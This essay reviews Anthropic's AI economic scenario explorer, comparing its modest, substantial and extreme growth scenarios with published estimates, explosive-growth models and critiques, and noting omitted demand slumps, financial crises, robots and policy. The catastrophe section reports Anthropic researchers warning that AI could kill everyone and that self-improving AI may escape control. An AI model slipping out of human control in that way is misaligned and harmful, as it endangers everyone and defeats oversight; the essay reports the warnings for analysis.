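Under the explorer's equation for ideas, growth becomes explosive if research effort rises by more than 2.86 percent each time ideas grow by 1 percent. Discoveries then come faster and growth keeps accelerating, whereas a smaller rise in research effort would cause discoveries to slow down.

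In the explorer, 1 percent more ideas eventually raises GDP, and with it research effort, by about 1 percent. That is well short of the 2.86 percent needed for growth to take off by itself. But if new ideas also produced better AI researchers, and companies could run as many copies of them as their computers allowed, research effort could rise much more.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for an economy with several kinds of research and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives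 a similar condition in dollars: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, which leads to a singularity within six years. At a singularity, output in the equations becomes infinite. In practice, this means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The extreme scenario automates more than five times that 5 percent share of the economy's work, but it cannot produce this kind of acceleration. Where the automation happens and what feedback it creates matter more here than the total amount.

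It is still unknown whether the real feedback is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback included, and measuring the returns to research when the economy is not growing at its usual steady rate, which is when an explosion would occur. The six-year figure therefore comes from one set of assumptions about quantities that economists have barely measured.

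### Weak links

Charles Jones, who helped write the explorer's model, is also known for a leading argument against rapid growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do some tasks extremely fast, but people still have to do the others. Jones calls these remaining tasks weak links because they limit output, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain.

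The explorer includes a version of this argument by setting the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work. Even if it did that work at no cost, TFP would rise by at most 49 percent. If the elasticity were 0.2, making tasks even harder to substitute for one another, the limit would be 28 percent. To raise output beyond the limit, AI has to take over more tasks.

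Jones and Tonetti used US data from the past 40-plus years to estimate how fast such an economy would grow. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, they found that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. The 4 percent gain works out to roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over about 14 years, slightly less than the modest scenario reaches by 2030.

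The essay's best objection is that companies have strong reasons to direct innovation at bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, regardless of which ones limit output. But if a few tasks limited output, their value would rise, and so would the reward for automating them. The essay also argues that estimates from earlier decades may no longer apply now that AI can act almost as a digital worker in software engineering. Neither point shows how fast AI will automate the remaining tasks, and some of them, such as work that customers want a person to do, may be hard to automate however much companies spend.

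This is also where Jones and Tonetti differ from Davidson and colleagues, who find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Both results can be correct, because weak links keep growth low only if AI leaves some hard-to-automate tasks to people for decades instead of taking over each new bottleneck.

Jones (2026) writes in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal version of the essay, that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to a disclosure in the translation, Jones became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford. Anthropic first approached Jones about a job after the article was finished.

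### The case against double-digit growth

Ben Moll and Alex Imas published their essay *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) on the day Anthropic released the explorer. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively and accept that, in a textbook growth model, this can lead to explosive economic growth. When machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because it requires five conditions to hold at once.

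| Condition | In the extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy | Partly met: automation rises from about 1% of all work to 27% in three and a half years, but only in knowledge work |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI automates | Not met: spending on an automated task falls by about a third |
| Customers buy the extra output and firms invest to produce it | Assumed: the capital stock ends up 56% larger than without AI |
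| AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value | Assumed: the model has no such incidents |
| Technology advances explosively because AI automates research | Not met: ideas grow by 2.0% a year instead of 1.7% |

The extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth with two of the five conditions unmet, so not all five are necessary in this model. TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year, as AI rapidly takes over work that people used to do. Most of the remaining growth comes from the investment boom.

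However, this growth can't last. If the scenario's curves for capability and adoption continued after 2030, AI would be doing 57 percent of all work by the start of 2033. The model caps that share at 62.4 percent, so AI would have little knowledge work left to take over. Growth would then depend on making the same work even cheaper, which adds less and less to output because of the weak links. Explosive research or the automation of physical work could keep growth high, but the model includes neither. Moll and Imas's conditions are therefore more convincing as requirements for many years of double-digit growth than for one or two.

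Moll has also bet against explosive growth. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a bet on whether real US GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. If the losers pay in full, anyone who thinks the probability of such growth is above 20 percent should expect to profit on average by betting on it. In the extreme scenario, GDP per person grows by about 16 percent in 2029, which would settle the bet.

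Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast, which makes them less pessimistic than their conclusion might suggest. To show how large that is, they suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Incomes would double in that time with growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Their baseline is a little below the 5.4 percent that the substantial scenario reaches in its final year and about twice the modest scenario's 2.4 percent.

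### The range of published estimates

Published estimates are hard to compare because some give a total gain in GDP and others give extra growth per year. The table converts them to annual growth rates, adding any extra growth to the model's normal 2 percent.

| Estimate | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 2.1% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), to 2035 | 2.1% |
| Jones and Tonetti, to 2040 | 2.3% |
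| **Modest scenario, final year** | **2.4%** |
| OECD (2025), United States, over ten years | 2.4–3.3% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 3.5% |
| Baseline of Moll and Imas, next 10 to 15 years | 4–5% |
| **Substantial scenario, final year** | **5.4%** |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–15% |
| **Extreme scenario, final year** | **15.4%** |
| GATE, with 30% of tasks automated | above 20% |
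| Leopold Aschenbrenner, coming decade | 30% or more |

The modest scenario fits well with the economic studies at the top of the table. The OECD's range starts near the modest scenario's final growth rate and extends most of the way to the Goldman Sachs estimate.

The substantial scenario is further from the middle than Korinek and colleagues suggest when they match it with the Goldman Sachs estimate. At Goldman's rate, GDP would take more than five years to gain 8.3 percent, while in the scenario nearly all of that gain comes within three and a half years. They also group the scenario with the Penn Wharton projection, in which AI raises GDP by only about 1.5 percent by 2035, less than the modest scenario's gain by 2030.

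Moll and Imas quote Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on how much growth AI could bring, and his range is close to the company's extreme scenario. Predictions this high come mostly from people at AI companies. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground. The essay suggests that the cause may be the beliefs they started with rather than their beliefs about AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of growth at about 2 percent needs a great deal of evidence to expect 15 percent, and the three years of national accounts since ChatGPT's release haven't provided it.

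## What no setting of the tool can show

People who expect growth of 2 percent or 15 percent a year can enter their views in the explorer, but they can't enter a stock market crash, a ban on new data centers or a robot that cooks, because the model has no equations for them. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and write that later versions may cover some, such as weak consumer demand. They don't suggest this for recessions, financial disruption, politics or catastrophic risks, though they think any of these could be important in every scenario.

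### When laid-off workers stop spending

The explorer can't show how layoffs spread when people spend less. A laid-off accountant eats out less, a restaurant that loses enough of these customers lays off a waiter, and the waiter then spends less too. As Nolan pointed out, the explorer calculates GDP only from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. In the model, employers outside knowledge work never lay anyone off because of AI, and unemployment among their workers falls from 5.4 percent to about 3.9 percent in the extreme scenario. If a slump raised that rate to 10 percent instead, national unemployment would be about 14.5 percent rather than 11.9 percent.

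Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth seem to have neglected this possibility. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas reviewed a collection of forecasts and the papers behind them. Every forecast was for positive growth, and Imas found no discussion of a collapse in demand.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might keep automating even if they could see the damage to their own sales. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30, so a firm that automates it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. In an industry of 100 equal firms, the firm that automated the task loses only 35 cents of those sales, and the other firms lose the rest.

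Each firm therefore gains by automating, whatever the others do. Firms stop because each further task is harder to automate, but by then they have automated about twice as many tasks as would maximize their combined profit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies, including retraining, a universal basic income and taxes on capital income. Only a tax on automation, equal to the sales other firms lose from each automated task, fully corrects the problem.

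Their model covers a single industry, and in its basic version the owners spend none of their profits there. They find that firms still automate too much when owners do spend. But firms in the basic version produce the same amount however weak demand is, so lower spending reduces prices and profits without causing further layoffs. The model can explain why companies would automate too much, but it can't show how deep a slump would be.

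In the extreme scenario, extra demand has to come mainly from investment, because total pay barely changes. The investment required is so large that on paper the economy has too much demand. But companies invest on that scale only if they expect customers. If they lost confidence, nobody else would spend enough to make up for it. A central bank would normally cut interest rates in a slump, but the model has no central bank.

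### The data-center boom

Investment can also lift the economy above the explorer's path for a while, because the model leaves out the demand that building data centers creates. In the IMF magazine article *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, Estevao (2026) credits AI-related investment with a large share of US growth. In the third quarter of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher than a year earlier, while manufacturing and construction lagged. Estevao also warns that GDP statistics overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count the spending at once, and understate AI's wider effect on productivity.

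The spending is large enough to make one scenario look like another. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the five largest cloud companies spent roughly $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, with estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The $335 billion increase in 2027 equals about 1 percent of US GDP. If the companies spent it all on American goods and services, it would add about a percentage point to growth, nearly the whole 2027 gap between the modest scenario's 2.2 percent and the substantial scenario's 3.3 percent. The actual boost would be smaller because the companies import many of their chips and build some data centers abroad.

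The boost also ends as soon as spending stops rising. If the companies spent $1.09 trillion again in 2028, data centers would add nothing to growth that year, and a cut in spending would reduce growth.

Even this boom is small compared with what the larger scenarios require. Estevao writes that data centers worldwide may need $6.7 trillion by 2030. The substantial scenario adds $16 trillion of capital in the United States alone, though that includes every kind of building and machine. The model treats all capital as a single good that loses 5 percent of its value a year. AI chips become obsolete much faster, so companies would probably have to spend more of the extra GDP on replacing them than the model assumes.

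### Recessions and financial stress

The United States has had a recession about once every seven years since 1945, but the explorer's economy grows smoothly in every scenario. An ordinary recession would lower GDP and raise unemployment for a year or two, regardless of AI's effects. Axios notes that unrelated economic shocks could hide early signs of which scenario is under way.

A crisis that started with AI companies would be more serious, and Gizmodo criticized Anthropic for leaving out a possible AI bubble. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how large a boom would justify companies' investment. The estimate reflects what managers expect, and they can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers needed, and many went bankrupt. If companies have overinvested in AI too, they will stop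 building, shareholders will have less to spend, and lenders with losses will lend less to everyone else.

Investors could lose money even if AI works well. Nolan reported that the price businesses pay for a million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March, from about $1.15 to $0.68. Ramp's Kharazian described a price war that will make it harder for AI companies to profit from selling tokens. Lower prices benefit users at the expense of anyone who financed the data centers. The explorer can't show AI working well while its investors lose money, because it has only one return to capital, which rises in all three scenarios.

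### Robots

In the model, AI never does physical work, so other occupations always have room for displaced knowledge workers. Anthropic gives "hyper-capable robots" on the explorer's page as an example of what the scenarios leave out, and Korinek and colleagues give robotics as their main reason for stopping at 2030. But the occupations they treat as out of AI's reach include driving, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities.

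Capable robots would raise GDP, but they would also take away some of the jobs that displaced knowledge workers could move into. In the substantial scenario, other occupations eventually need 7.9 percent more workers. The model's equations imply that this increase would disappear if robots took over about 12 percent of the work in those occupations without creating new tasks. In the extreme scenario, the threshold is about 45 percent.

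Oddly, adding robots to the equations in this way would reduce unemployment. In the model, AI raises unemployment only when people have to move from one group of occupations to the other. If AI and robots reduced the need for both groups equally, nobody would have to move, and everyone's pay would adjust immediately to keep them employed, because only the gap between knowledge workers' pay and the general wage is slow to change. To be useful for studying robots, the model would need a different explanation of unemployment as well as a higher limit on what AI can do.

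### Taxes, benefits and a pause

The model has no unemployment benefits, no regulation and no taxes except a lump-sum tax that pays for research. It also leaves out political obstacles, such as the opposition to data centers and the demands for a pause in AI development that Axios mentions. Users can imitate a slowdown by lowering the 2030 values for capability or adoption. But both follow smooth curves to those values, so users can't show two years of rapid progress followed by a sudden stop.

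Government policy could improve the results for workers. Unemployment benefits would help people keep spending, which protects other people's jobs. Simpler licensing rules would make it easier to become an electrician. Users could represent this by entering a shorter job search.

In June, three months before the explorer's release, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that sorts its proposals by the unemployment rate.

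| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, licensing reform, tax credits for firms that retrain workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, aid for workers in the hardest-hit industries, payments for basic needs |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possibly a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, including on AI use |

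The substantial scenario, with 4.6 percent unemployment, belongs in the first tier. The extreme scenario's 11.9 percent is above the second tier's level but doesn't clearly reach the third, since US unemployment hit 14.8 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in the Great Depression. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) had already sorted nine ideas similarly, from training grants for nearly all scenarios to sovereign wealth funds for the fastest-moving ones.

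Some of these proposals address problems that the explorer can't show. The framework recommends income support partly because it will "sustain demand". At the second tier's level of unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules that slow displacement, but only if they apply to every firm, because a firm that slows down alone loses business to its competitors. This is close to the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. According to Zhao (赵), McCrory compared a tax on tokens, as a way to discourage excessive adoption, to taxes on carbon and tobacco. But in the explorer, one firm's automation never causes other firms to lose customers.

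### Catastrophe

The evening before the explorer's release, three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes their posts. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that people building AI believe this could happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the probability of it happening within the next decade above 10 percent and added that the company doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI systems, agreed about the danger but gave no number. Some later accounts, including Nolan's, attribute the 10 percent figure to all three.

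Gizmodo's headline said the explorer left off the "everybody dies" outcome, and the article accused Anthropic of not addressing the issue. The accusation is partly unfair, because both the explorer's page and the technical report state that they exclude catastrophic risks. But neither discusses how likely these risks are or which scenarios they affect most.

The omission probably matters most in the extreme scenario. Anthropic thinks this scenario would likely require AI that improves itself, and Axios reports that people inside the AI companies expect such systems to be much harder to predict or control. The AI that makes the economy a third larger in this scenario could therefore also make a catastrophe more likely, but the explorer shows only the economic gain.

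Anyone who uses the explorer's results as a forecast implicitly assumes that the risk is zero. A reader can doubt Hubinger's number without believing that. According to Axios, critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract favorable regulation. Axios also acknowledges that nobody can validate such vague warnings.

### Anthropic's interest in the results

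Anthropic makes money when people use AI, and its own data help determine the model's values for capability, automation and the productivity gain. Korinek and colleagues also used Claude as a research and writing assistant.

Korinek was on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council by October 2025 and later helped organize the economists' July statement, which Anthropic's chief economist signed. Fortune (2026) quoted Korinek as saying of the economy at the time, "We are driving in the fog." The explorer's creators therefore also advocate preparing for large changes.

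It is hard to say which way these interests would bias the results, since high growth appeals to investors and mass unemployment invites regulation. Korinek and colleagues could have made AI look far more valuable by using the productivity gain estimated from Claude conversations, but they chose much lower values. Their omissions are easier to criticize. The model leaves out slumps in demand, financial crises and catastrophes, which would make the outcome worse, and without them every scenario ends with a richer country. But it also leaves out things that would make the outcome better, including the value of AI in unpaid work at home, most productivity growth in older machines, and the possibility that AI speeds up AI research.

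Korinek and colleagues published the 44 equations that the model solves for each month and a source or reason for nearly every parameter, so a skeptical economist could check much of the work and rebuild the model with different assumptions. The outside economists who commented on a draft found real problems, and their comments weren't endorsements. According to Marginal Revolution, one of them, Ben Moll, bet $40,000 in August against the kind of growth the extreme scenario produces.

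The usage data are harder for outsiders to check. In its policy framework, Anthropic concedes that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story" and calls for rules requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their systems. Comparable data from OpenAI and Google would show whether Claude's users are typical.

The model's gaps could also affect which labor-market policies Anthropic studies, because the company plans to use the model to help choose them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on such policies. A model without demand effects would undervalue unemployment benefits, since it leaves out the jobs they save by helping people keep spending.

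Anthropic expects to revise the explorer, but it doesn't appear to have released a version after 1.0 by early December 2026. Korinek and colleagues already plan to link growth to the return savers require. They also suggest adding differences in how easily companies adopt AI, which industries each region depends on, and how costly it is for different groups of people to move or retrain. Those differences would show more clearly who loses. They mention the effects of weak demand as another possible addition, which would probably change the unemployment figures more.
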